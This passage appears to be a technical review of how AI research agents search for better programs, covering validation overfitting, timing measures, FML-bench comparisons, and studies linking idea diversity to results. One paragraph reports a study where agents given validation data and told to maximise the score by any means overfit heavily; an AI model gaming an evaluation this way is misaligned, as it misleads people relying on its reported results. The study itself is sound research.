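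Scores on a small validation set can greatly overstate accuracy on unseen questions. Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored better on the validation set. The final validation score exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how badly a search can overfit when it has very little validation data. A coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on the full set, and it checked its methods against results from six models. Over 34 attempts, it cut the validation error from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results it never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. The search's best-so-far curve would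 have shown steady progress even though predictions for the seventh model did not improve.

With plenty of validation data, overfitting can nearly disappear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let research agents search for up to several hundred iterations on eight datasets, most with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. Results on the validation data stayed close to results on data the agents never saw throughout the search. In a second set of runs, the agents learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best, and the gaps between validation and unseen results on the five classification datasets were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

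Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are too simple to capture many quirks of a particular validation set. A fresh agent given a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (word fragments) usually matched the original agent's result. The amount of data probably also explains some of the good agreement between validation and unseen results, since 5,000 examples would cut the inflation in the example of 100 equal programs to about 1.4 points. Large gaps appeared when they gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), a related study of automatic tuning, found such overfitting to be common, usually mild and occasionally severe.

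A large gap can come from unreliable scoring as well as from an agent adapting its programs to the validation data. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRA2* on 30 past data-science competitions. When agents scored their own programs with changing splits of the data, results stagnated between 24 and 72 hours at a level that would have beaten about 56% of human entries. With a fixed split and hidden labels, results rose from 72% to 76% over the same period. Choosing the final program with data that hadn't been used in the search made little further difference, which suggests that inconsistent scoring was the main cause. The signed gap would be positive in either case, so distinguishing the two causes requires checking how the agent obtained its scores.

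### Four measures of timing

The best-so-far curve shows the highest validation gain the agent has reached up to each step, so it can stay level or rise but never fall. If $P_t$ is its height at step $t$ and the budget is $T$ steps, the area under the curve is the average height:

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_t$$

The late-gain fraction is the share of the final gain that the agent made in the second half of the budget:

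$$\text{late-gain fraction}=\frac{P_T-P_{T/2}}{P_T}$$

The first-improvement step is the first step with a validation result above the baseline. The best-improvement step is the first step with the best validation result of the run.

For example, two agents might each have a budget of 10 steps and a final gain of 0.2. The first makes the whole gain at step 2, so its curve is at 0.2 for nine steps. Its area is 9 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.18, and its late-gain fraction is 0. The second makes the whole gain at step 9, so its curve is at 0.2 for only two steps. Its area is 2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.04, and its late-gain fraction is 1. The table adds two more complicated runs.

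| Validation gain reached | First-improvement step | Best-improvement step | Late-gain fraction | Area | Area ÷ final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 at step 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 at step 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 at step 1, 0.2 at step 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 at step 2, 0.4 at step 9 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The third run has the earliest first improvement, but it made nine tenths of its gain at step 9. The first-improvement step is therefore not very informative unless the improvement was large enough to matter. A trivial late gain can likewise move the best-improvement step to the end of the run.

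In FML-bench, The AI Scientist v2 first beat the baseline at step 16 on average, later than any other agent. It made 30% of its gain in the second half, and AIRA made 32%. Yet The AI Scientist v2 finished with the highest average score and AIRA was near the bottom. A high late-gain fraction can therefore mean either that an agent kept finding improvements or that it wasted the first half.

All four measures use validation results, so the luck described above affects them too. If 100 independent attempts were all as good as the baseline, the best-so-far curve would still rise by chance. The highest score would be equally likely to occur at any step, so the best-improvement step would average about 50, and about a tenth of the curve's expected final height would come from the second half. The AI Scientist v1, which plans its ideas in advance, averages 49 for the best-improvement step and 0.11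 for the second-half share. Most of its gains were much too large to be luck, but these averages are consistent with an agent whose later ideas do not build on the earlier ones.

### The area and the final gain

The best-so-far curve never falls, so its last point, the final validation gain, is its highest. The area is the average of all the points, so it cannot exceed that final gain. An agent that ends with a gain of 0.1 has an area of at most 0.1, however quickly it works. An agent that gains 1.0 at step 9 of 10 has an area of 0.20, more than the 0.18 of the agent that gained 0.2 at step 2.

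A high area therefore reflects a large gain, an early gain or both. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this overlap in definition when they relate the area to final test results. The validation gain limits the area, but the test gain does not. The AI Scientist v1 has an average area of 0.136, above its average test gain of 0.132, which is possible only because its validation gains were larger than its test gains.

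Dividing the area by the final validation gain removes the effect of the gain's size. The two agents in the example then score 0.9 and 0.2, and these scores would not change if both final gains were ten times larger. The division also stops tasks with large gains from dominating an average across tasks. About nine tenths of Autoresearch's average undivided area in FML-bench comes from the half of the tasks where improvements were easiest to find.

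The divided area, however, gives an agent that stalls early a better speed score than one that does equally well and then improves further. The agent in the last row of the table matched the first agent up to step 8 and then doubled its gain, but its score is 0.55 instead of 0.9. The ratio is also unstable when the final gain is tiny, and undefined when it is zero. It can be interpreted only alongside the final gain.

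Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have long faced these problems. They measure an algorithm's anytime performance, meaning the quality of its best solution at every possible budget, and often summarise it with the "area over the convergence curve". This is the same kind of average, inverted because their algorithms usually seek low values. The result depends on which values count as best and worst. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) set the worst value at 100 for functions with five dimensions but at 100 million for functions with thirty, because 100 was too hard to reach on some of the larger problems. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) notes this dependence on scale and describes a fuller alternative, the estimated probability that an algorithm reaches a given quality within a given budget. For a research agent,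 that could be the share of runs that gain at least 0.1 within 20 steps. This measure would avoid penalising later progress, but it needs more than three runs per task to be informative.

### Steps, budgets and missing values

FML-bench counts steps but not the deliberation between them, so an agent that thinks for longer before each step may need fewer steps and look faster, even if it takes more time and tokens. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) instead plots best-so-far scores against hours, which favours agents that run quick experiments.

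The timing measures also assume a fixed budget. If an agent makes its only gain at step 40, its late-gain fraction is 0 with a budget of 100 steps but 1 with a budget of 50, even though the agent did the same thing. When runs differ in length, Li and colleagues carry the best score of a shorter run forward to a common end point. This is reasonable for measuring what a user would have at each point, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped from one that continued without finding anything better.

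A run that never beats the baseline has no first-improvement step, and Zou and colleagues exclude such runs, 19 of their 324, from that measure. Excluding them can make an unreliable agent look better than it is. For example, an agent that improves at step 5 in one run and never in two others has an average first-improvement step of 5. An agent that improves at steps 5, 20 and 35 has an average of 20, although it beat the baseline in all three runs.

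*LLaMEA-BO* (2025), in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms, is stricter and gives any algorithm that fails to run an area of zero. A similar rule for the first-improvement step would count a run without improvement as step 101, but that number is arbitrary and would understate the failure if the agent needed 1,000 steps. Reporting the share of runs that never improved alongside the average for the rest avoids inventing a number.

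## Controlled comparisons of search strategies

A controlled comparison varies only the agents' strategy. In the first version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues concluded that broad exploration worked best, but the three agents they compared also had different tools and ran on different models. The second version, from May 2026, standardises far more, and its results are less clear-cut.

### What FML-bench holds fixed

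Six agents attempted each of the 18 tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs. The tasks come from ten areas of machine learning, such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each task starts from an established method with public code. Every run used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same software, which hid the test data until the end.

The shared editor takes an agent's instruction, calls the model once and applies the change. It doesn't consult documentation or respond to compiler errors.

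Giving both agents the same editor rules out the possibility that one wins only because its editor is more reliable. If one agent's usual editor ruins a third of its edits and the other's ruins a tenth, the second agent gets more usable experiments out of 100 steps, so it could win even with a worse rule for choosing them.

To get this control, Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor, literature search, tools for reading plots, and any repeated training within a step to average out chance. They acknowledge that the full systems might do better, but argue that averaging over repeated training makes scores more precise without changing the direction of the search. That is doubtful, because an agent that builds on its best result will build on the wrong program if that program scored highest by chance. Zou and colleagues also had to rewrite Autoresearch, originally a set of written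 instructions for Claude Code to interpret, as a fixed program.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the search rule, because each agent keeps its own prompts and memory. Prompts alone can make a large difference. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on packing circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

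Removing tools may also change how much a strategy can achieve. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), the AIRA paper, varied both the search rule and the operators (the actions an agent uses to modify a program) and found that good results depended on the combination. More advanced search rules added little with AIDE's operators, according to the summary in *ScienceFlow* (2026). The plain editor in FML-bench could therefore be reducing the measured advantage of a more complex strategy.

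### The ranking and how firm it is

Gains are again shares of each metric's full range, and the last two columns below recalculate the averages without certain tasks.

| Agent | Mean gain | Best of three runs | Mean without three open-ended scales | Mean without two decisive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 (tree) | 0.193 | 0.245 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.192 | 0.239 | 0.162 | 0.157 |
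| AIDE (tree) | 0.178 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary) | 0.151 | 0.190 | 0.116 | 0.157 |
| The AI Scientist v1 (separate ideas) | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.145 |
| AIRA (tree) | 0.132 | 0.180 | 0.085 | 0.143 |

Judging by how much the three runs on each task varied, most of the averages have a standard error (typical chance error) of about 0.01. The top three agents are therefore indistinguishable, and the difference of 0.001 between the top two is too small to be meaningful. The top two lead OpenEvolve by 2.5 to 3 times the standard error of the difference, which is probably not due to chance.

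Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, which is large on some tasks. On the digit-forgetting task, The AI Scientist v2 gained 0.727 in one run, and its gains in the other two work out to about 0.25 and 0.07. On the task with misleading colours, AIRA averaged 0.165 with a standard deviation of 0.211.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. On the task of hiding a classifier's training images from an attacker, Autoresearch, AIDE and The AI Scientist v2 gained between 0.48 and 0.58, while the other three agents gained 0.03 or less. On the digit-forgetting task, the top two gained at least 0.35 and the others gained at most 0.17. Without these two tasks, four of the six agents average between 0.157 and 0.165, so most of the gap between the leaders and OpenEvolve comes from two of the 18 tasks.

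The leaders still do well on a measure that ignores the size of the gains. Zou and colleagues compared every pair of agents on each task and calculated how often each agent won. The AI Scientist v2 won 58.5% of its comparisons and Autoresearch won 57.4%. When Zou and colleagues repeated the calculation with a seventh agent, OpenEvolve won 52.8%, ahead of AIDE at 49.4%, and AIRA was clearly last at 28.4%.

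Three tasks measure errors that have no natural worst value. For these, Zou and colleagues use the baseline's error as the worst value, so the gain is the share of that error the agent removed. In one of them, the agent has to make a language model forget a set of fictional authors. Average gains on this task ran from 0.79 to 0.97, and it accounts for 26% to 41% of each agent's total.

A gain of 0.97 on the forgetting task is also less complete than it sounds, because the scale is the logarithm of a p-value. The gain corresponds to a p-value of roughly one in 100,000, so a statistical test still easily distinguishes the model from one that never saw the authors. Leaving out all three tasks lowers every average but hardly changes the ranking.

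### Two routes to the same score

The two leading agents searched quite differently, and OpenEvolve differently again.

| Measure | The AI Scientist v2 | Autoresearch | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 139.6 | 110.6 | 42.4 |
| Effective dimension | 1.45 | 1.71 | 3.72 |
| Uniqueness | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.080 |
| First-improvement step | 16.5 | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| Best-improvement step | 74 | 91 | 71 |
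| Late-gain fraction | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Valid step ratio | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The AI Scientist v2 follows a fixed timetable, which probably explains much of its slow start. It spends the first 10 steps on a basic implementation, the next 20 on tuning settings, then 50 on "creative research" and 20 on refinement. It also keeps a journal of earlier successes and failures, which it includes in the prompt for new code. Autoresearch has no timetable or journal. It started improving sooner and lost fewer steps to failures, but both systems reached the same level in the end.

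OpenEvolve's reach may be short because its population divides the 100 steps among several lines of descent, so no line can accumulate as many edits as a single greedy line could. Zou and colleagues adjusted the population size and the timing of exchanges between populations to suit the budget, but 100 steps may still be too few for this strategy.

The hand-labelled edits are more alike than the profiles suggest. Most of each agent's edits changed the learning recipe, such as the loss function, optimiser or training schedule. Zou and colleagues connect the remaining differences to what each strategy preserves. Autoresearch discards any change that doesn't improve the result immediately, so small changes to the recipe are its safest choice. OpenEvolve's archive can keep a program that prepares the data in an unusual way, even if it isn't the best program. The AI Scientist v2 reserves half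 its budget for bolder ideas, which may be why it redesigned networks more often.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them, for example by removing the timetable. One person labelled all the edits, so it is unknown whether a second person would have agreed with the labels.

The failure labels also matter for interpreting the ranking. If an agent often runs out of time, its low score may be partly due to the benchmark's time limit rather than its strategy.

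### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues attribute the near tie at the top to differences between tasks. They argue that greedy search does well when many small edits improve the result, but that an agent pursuing several directions at once has a better chance of making progress when most edits fail.

To test this, they define the opportunity density of a run as

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_{k\in\mathcal P}\text{gain}_k}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal P} d_k/d_{\max}}$$

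Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of steps whose result beats the baseline, $d_k$ is the distance of step $k$ from the starting program in embedding space, and $d_{\max}$ is the reach of the run. For example, if two steps beat the baseline, one by 0.1 at half the reach and the other by 0.3 at the full reach, the density is (0.1 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.27. A task's density is the average over its 18 runs.

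Zou and colleagues called the nine tasks above the median "dense" and the other nine "sparse". Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks, with an average gain of 0.349, but sixth of seven agents on the sparse tasks, with 0.035. The seven included their own AdaptiveSearch, which switches from greedy to broader search when progress stalls. It came second on the dense tasks and first on the sparse ones.

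The argument is about how often an edit helps, but the formula does not measure this. Each successful step adds to both sums, so if all successful steps have the same gain and distance, a run with one successful step has the same density as a run with fifty. A single distant attempt can also raise the density, because it makes the other distances small by comparison.

The comparison is also partly circular. Zou and colleagues split the tasks after the runs, and they calculated density from the gains of the agents being compared, including Autoresearch. A task is therefore more likely to count as dense if Autoresearch does well on it. For example, training an image classifier under a strict privacy guarantee counts as dense, with a density of 0.144. Autoresearch gained 0.054 on this task, while no other original agent averaged more than 0.006 and three of the others gained nothing.

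The sparse task closest to the cutoff is the one with misleading colours, at 0.118. Autoresearch did worst on it, while three agents gained more than 0.23. If these two tasks swapped groups, Autoresearch would rise from fifth to third among the original six agents on the sparse tasks and would still rank first on the dense tasks.

Ranks on individual tasks give the idea somewhat better support. Autoresearch ranked first of the six on six tasks, four of them dense, and last on four tasks, all of them sparse. A cleaner test would apply a fixed set of small edits to each starting program before any agent runs, count how many improve it, and use that count to predict which strategy will win.

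There is independent evidence that tasks differ in how much search helps. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary systems on five tasks with a method that doesn't search, but asks the model for thousands of separate programs and keeps the best. With equal spending on model usage, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23 to 28% in the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues attribute the larger gains to a long series of possible improvements, so that editing a good program keeps producing better ones. Because they compared evolution with a method that doesn't search, their conclusion doesn't depend on sorting tasks by how much the search systems themselves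 improved.

### Changing the model instead of the strategy

Zou and colleagues also kept Autoresearch fixed and ran it on three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro won the most tasks and had the highest mean gain, median gain and valid step ratio. GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens and came close to Gemini 3.1 Pro in mean gain, but its median gain was much lower, so its mean depended on large gains in a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved fastest, then levelled off at a lower final gain than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

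The ranking of the six agents comes entirely from runs with GPT-5.4. A different strategy might work better with another model. For instance, a model whose progress levels off early could benefit more from a strategy that forces it to try something new. The FML-bench results can't show whether the ranking would change, because Zou and colleagues varied the model for only one agent.

AIRA finished well behind AIDE in FML-bench but slightly ahead of it in *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which used more than one model and let the agents use their own tools. *MARS* gave both agents 24 hours and the same hardware for each of 75 past data-science competitions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIDE earned a medal in 23.1% of attempts and AIRA in 24.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the figures were 32.4% and 37.8%. The reversal has several possible causes, because the tasks and budgets differ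 as well as the tools. With the newer model, AIRA submitted a valid entry 98% of the time and AIDE 83%, which suggests that reliability contributed to the reversal.

The newer model added 9 points for AIDE and 13 for AIRA, far more than the difference between the two agents. The software around a model can still matter. Chen and colleagues built an agent called MARS, which earned medals in 43.1% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It combines tree search with a memory for lessons and a method of splitting programs into modules. Its performance fell when they removed either the memory or the modules, or replaced the tree search with a greedy rule.

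### Adding one component at a time

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from greedy search and added the components of more complex systems one by one, rather than replacing the whole agent, which changes many things at once. They tested 30 versions on 12 combinations of four open models and three mathematical problems, and each version generated the same number of programs. They ran each version five times per combination, but ran the greedy baseline 30 or 100 times so they knew how good a result it could produce by luck.

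The most successful version built on a random earlier program 20% of the time and on the best program otherwise. In 91% of simulated comparisons, its best-of-five results beat greedy search's on most of the 12 combinations. But among 30 versions, one is likely to look good by chance, and after correction for this, the version's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.68). The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, at 3%. Tree search helped on some combinations, especially on the Heilbronn problem. The models were fairly small and the problems were all mathematical, so the result may not apply to stronger models or to research tasks.

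Gideoni and colleagues found that even cruder methods perform well. With a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, sampling programs independently matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Sampling in rounds, with some earlier programs in the prompt, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so its score is uncertain. On one problem, searching had lowered the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). They then rewrote the mathematical formulation so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482.

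The best strategy can depend on how many times each one is run. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on several tasks. On a task about planning data broadcasts, the system EvoX had the worst expected result if run once, but the best if run 40 times with only the best result kept.

Which strategy comes out ahead can also depend on whether the budget is measured in time or attempts. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compared two ways of speeding up small numerical programs called kernels: a language model that decides what to try next, and a tree search whose rule is fixed in code. After 24 hours each, the language model was ahead in 35 of 38 comparisons, but it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. At equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead in only 15. Each side had one run, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the tree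 search would have won on a benchmark with a step limit, like FML-bench.

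## Do process measures predict the final result?

A process measure would help someone choose an agent or stop a poor run early if runs that did better on the measure also tended to end with better results. Zou and colleagues looked for such correlations in both versions of FML-bench, and the two versions support different conclusions about broad exploration.

### Eight tasks and three agents

The first version, released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, had eight tasks. The AI Scientist v1 and AIDE each ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1. Each of these five combinations ran three times on each task.

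Zou and colleagues found a positive correlation between exploration diversity and results on five of the eight tasks. The correlation was 0.84 on the digit-forgetting task, 0.63 on classifying images from a few examples, and 0.53 on a fairness task. It was slightly negative on the tasks about estimating treatment effects (−0.20) and protecting privacy (−0.13). The AI Scientist v1, which tests many separate ideas, came first on four tasks when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zou and colleagues concluded in favour of broad exploration based on these results.

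They counted p-values up to 0.15 as suggestive evidence, which is a generous threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.) Even so, five such positive results in eight independent tests would be very unlikely by chance. The more serious problem is that the agents differed in many ways besides the breadth of their search.

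AIDE could edit only one file. On the few-examples task, it never beat the baseline with either model, although AIDE on GPT-5 had the highest average diversity of the five combinations.

Claude Code, which completed only 7% of its allotted steps, had an average diversity of 8.8, against 18 to 29 for the other agents. An agent that stops early has little time to explore, and a run with a single valid step has a diversity of zero. Each run's score was its best test result from any step, so a short run also has fewer chances of a good score. The comparison of agents used the best of three runs, also chosen on the test data. A longer run could therefore raise both diversity and score without one causing the other.

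A few unusual runs can produce a correlation of the size reported. Suppose that 12 of the 15 runs on a task show no relation between diversity and score, and that Claude Code's three runs are three standard deviations below the rest on both. The correlation over all 15 runs would be about 0.59 (p ≈ 0.02), entirely because of the difference between Claude Code and the other agents.

The AI Scientist v1 did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on GPT-5, although its runs were more diverse on GPT-5 (28.5 against 20.9). Zou and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is "not a decisive factor" when the agent stays the same and the model changes.

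### 324 runs on one model

The May 2026 version removed most of these differences by giving six agents the same model, editor and number of steps. Zou and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of each of 12 process measures with the final test gain. A rank correlation uses only the order of the runs, so a few huge gains cannot dominate it. The last two columns below separate runs on the nine "dense" tasks, where improvements came easily, from runs on the nine "sparse" ones.

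| Measure | All 324 runs | p-value | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the best-so-far curve | +0.784 | <0.001 | +0.830 | +0.589 |
| First-improvement step | −0.291 | <0.001 | −0.437 | +0.017 |
| Effective dimension | −0.140 | 0.011 | −0.122 | −0.065 |
| Reach | +0.115 | 0.039 | +0.043 | +0.026 |
| Best-improvement step | +0.104 | 0.060 | −0.100 | +0.184 |
| Validation-test gap | +0.097 | 0.080 | +0.053 | −0.180 |
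| Spread | +0.094 | 0.091 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| Running time | −0.094 | 0.090 | +0.171 | +0.072 |
| Valid step ratio | +0.086 | 0.122 | +0.160 | +0.007 |
| Late-gain fraction | −0.042 | 0.462 | −0.018 | +0.242 |
| Uniqueness | +0.012 | 0.823 | −0.050 | +0.026 |
| Tokens used | −0.005 | 0.935 | +0.087 | −0.067 |

Across all runs, four measures are significantly related to the final result at the usual 0.05 level. Zou and colleagues conclude that agents do better when they improve early and search far from the baseline in few directions. They find no clear difference from the number of distinct solutions or the amount of computing.

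In this larger and better controlled study, spread (called exploration diversity in the first version) correlated only weakly and non-significantly with the final result, so the first version's main finding did not replicate.

### The correlation of 0.784

Some of this correlation is built in, because the area cannot exceed the final validation gain. Zou and colleagues argue that 0.784 is far more than this overlap alone would produce, but they don't estimate its effect, and a rough calculation suggests they are wrong.

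If each run's area were its final gain multiplied by a speed factor, drawn evenly between 0.2 and 1 and independently of the gain, speed would have no predictive value. Area and final gain would still have a correlation of around 0.9. Final gains in FML-bench vary far more than the fivefold range of the speed factor, with task averages from 0.01 to 0.89, so ranking runs by area would give almost the same order as ranking them by gain. The reported correlation is lower, partly because it compares area with test gains, while the built-in overlap is with validation gains.

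A fairer test would measure how well an agent's gain by step 20 predicts its additional gain between steps 20 and 100. That is also closer to what someone needs to know when deciding whether to stop a run.

The late-gain fraction has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its correlation with the result on sparse tasks was +0.242, but a gain in the second half of a run raises both the late-gain fraction and the final gain.

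### Twelve tests

If 12 quantities are unrelated to the final result, independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.004. Area and the first-improvement step pass it easily, but effective dimension (p = 0.011) and reach (p = 0.039) do not.

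Bonferroni is strict. Other corrections accept a few false positives as long as they make up a small share of the findings. The most common of these, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, requires the third-smallest of 12 p-values to be below 0.0125 and the fourth-smallest to be below about 0.017. Effective dimension would narrowly pass, but reach would still fail.

The p-values are probably too small, because their calculation treats the 324 runs as independent. Each agent ran three times on each task, and runs of the same agent on the same task tend to be similar. If the three runs were always identical, there would be only 108 separate observations, and the p-value for effective dimension would rise from 0.011 to about 0.15. The true value is presumably between these two.

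### How pooling tasks creates a correlation

Combining runs from different tasks can produce a correlation that exists within none of the tasks. For example, an easy task might have long files, with every run's reach near 150 and gain near 0.3, while a hard task has short files, with reach near 80 and gain near 0.03. Even if runs with greater reach did no better within either task, the pooled data would show a positive correlation between reach and gain. It would arise only because the easy task has longer files.

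In FML-bench, the correlation between running time and performance changes sign when dense and sparse tasks are pooled. Longer runs did slightly worse over all tasks (−0.094), but better within the dense half (+0.171) and slightly better within the sparse half (+0.072). The sign changes because runs on dense tasks took about 21 hours on average and gained 0.28, while runs on sparse tasks took about 38 hours and gained 0.05.

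Reach is more like the imaginary example. It averages 102 on the dense tasks and 85 on the sparse ones, so part of its pooled correlation comes from differences between tasks. The correlation falls from +0.115 when the tasks are pooled to +0.043 and +0.026 within the two halves.

Reach may still matter despite these lower figures. Each half has only 162 runs, so its correlations have a standard error of about 0.08. If the true correlation were 0.115 in both halves, a test on one half would detect it only about three times in ten. Sorting the tasks by the gains from these same runs also narrows the range of gains in each half, which can weaken a real correlation. The correlation for effective dimension falls less than the one for reach, but it isn't statistically significant in either half.

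On dense tasks, runs that beat the baseline sooner clearly tended to end higher, but on sparse tasks the timing of the first improvement was unrelated to the final result. The AI Scientist v2 had the latest average first improvement on the sparse tasks, at about step 21, and also the highest average gain there among the original six agents. Stopping runs that were slow to improve on these tasks would often have meant stopping the best agent.

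Even the dense result may partly come from pooling different tasks. Average gains within that half range from about 0.01, for training a classifier under a strict privacy guarantee, to 0.89, for making a language model forget fictional authors. If agents start improving sooner on tasks that allow large gains, early improvement will predict the result across the pooled tasks even if it doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones on the same task.

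Ranking the 18 runs on each task against one another, then combining the results over tasks, would separate these explanations. Zou and colleagues did not report this analysis. They calculated correlations for each agent separately, but each correlation still combines runs from 18 tasks. Reach and effective dimension correlated significantly with the final result only for AIDE, at +0.329 and −0.346, and the correlation for effective dimension was positive for three of the six agents. Excluding area and the first-improvement step, 5 of the 60 agent-level correlations were significant, when about 3 would be expected by chance.

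When Zou and colleagues ran Autoresearch on three different models, no single measure of search behaviour explained the differences in quality.

### Diversity of first ideas on MLE-bench

Stronger evidence for diversity comes from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11,000 runs by agents on six models. An agent's score was the share of its attempts that would have won a medal in the original competition.

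These agents begin by drafting up to five solutions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded the type of machine-learning model in each draft, such as decision trees or an image network, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use type $i$. The entropy is 2 if an agent uses four types equally often, and 4 if it uses sixteen. Across complete passes through the 75 tasks, entropy correlated with the medal rate at 0.57.

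The entropy measure mixes variety among the drafts for one task with variety across tasks. Five drafts can have an entropy of at most 2.3, but the reported values run from roughly 2.5 to 4.5, so the distribution must combine drafts from many tasks. An agent that always chose tree-based models for tables and neural networks for images would get a fairly high entropy even if its five drafts for each task were identical. Counting the different model types among the first drafts for a single task avoids this problem, and that count also correlated with the medal rate.

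Both correlations could still be due to differences in model strength. The runs form two clusters. Those on o3 and two open models from OpenAI won more medals and used about 3.5 types per task, while those on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM won fewer and used about 2.8. A stronger model may produce both a wider range of methods and better code, so pooling runs across models raises the same problem as pooling them across tasks. The p-value is below one in a trillion, but its calculation assumes that repeated runs are independent, when they come from only a dozen combinations of model and agent.

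### Making the ideas more alike

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested for cause and effect by changing the diversity directly. They used two versions of AIRA, one greedy and one with tree search, both running on DeepSeek R1. Each version attempted each of 22 tasks ten times.

AIRA normally encourages variety by showing the model descriptions of its earlier drafts, telling it to vary its solutions, and asking for a simple first idea and more complex later ones. In the low-diversity condition, the researchers replaced the requests for variety and rising complexity with an instruction to propose ideas similar to the earlier drafts. This reduced variety as intended. The low-diversity agents used at most two types of model on 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the normal agents.

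The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for the greedy version and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the tree-search version. Other scores fell too, including the average position among human competitors. This is better evidence than a correlation because each comparison uses the same model and search rule.

About half of the fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. Normal agents also sometimes failed with T5, but they had other ideas to fall back on. In these two competitions, diversity helped mainly when the agent couldn't get an idea to work, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues suggest that this benefit may shrink as agents get better at programming.

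The experiment shows that telling an agent to repeat itself is harmful, but not that more diversity than usual would help. A separate test in the same paper gives reason to doubt that it would. The researchers removed all three sources of variety from the greedy agent without asking it for similar ideas. At the usual temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, this agent still won medals in 45% of attempts, practically the same as the normal agent. Temperatures from 0.05 to 2 gave medal rates between 44% and 46%. The harm therefore seems to come from the instruction to stay close to earlier ideas, and the usual encouragement to vary them may add little.

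### Similar formulas for ranking shares

*Report2Alpha-Bench* found a link between diversity and results in financial research. Four models each received seven broker reports and had seven rounds to develop formulas that rank shares by expected return. They saw results for 2022 and 2023, and the benchmark scored their work on market data from 2024 and 2025.

The similarity measure is the average correlation between the daily returns of formulas proposed in the same round. Over the 28 runs, it had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the final score (p = 0.024), so runs with more varied formulas tended to score higher.

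| Model | Similarity within a round | Final score | Average score of single formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.31 | 74.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.37 | 56.6 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 35.8 | 29.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.54 | 26.2 | 19.7 |

The scoring rule itself rewards variety. It builds a pool from the formulas that did best in 2022 and 2023, and admits a new one only if its returns have a correlation below 0.6 with those of every formula already in the pool. It then combines the pool and calculates the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. If $k$ equally good and equally volatile formulas each have a ratio $S$ and a correlation $r$ with one another, an equal mix has the ratio

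$$S\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Four formulas that each have a ratio of 2 would have a combined ratio of 2.9 if their correlation were 0.3, but only 2.4 if it were 0.6. On the benchmark's scale these are scores of 48 and 40, so the more varied set scores higher even though its individual formulas are no better.

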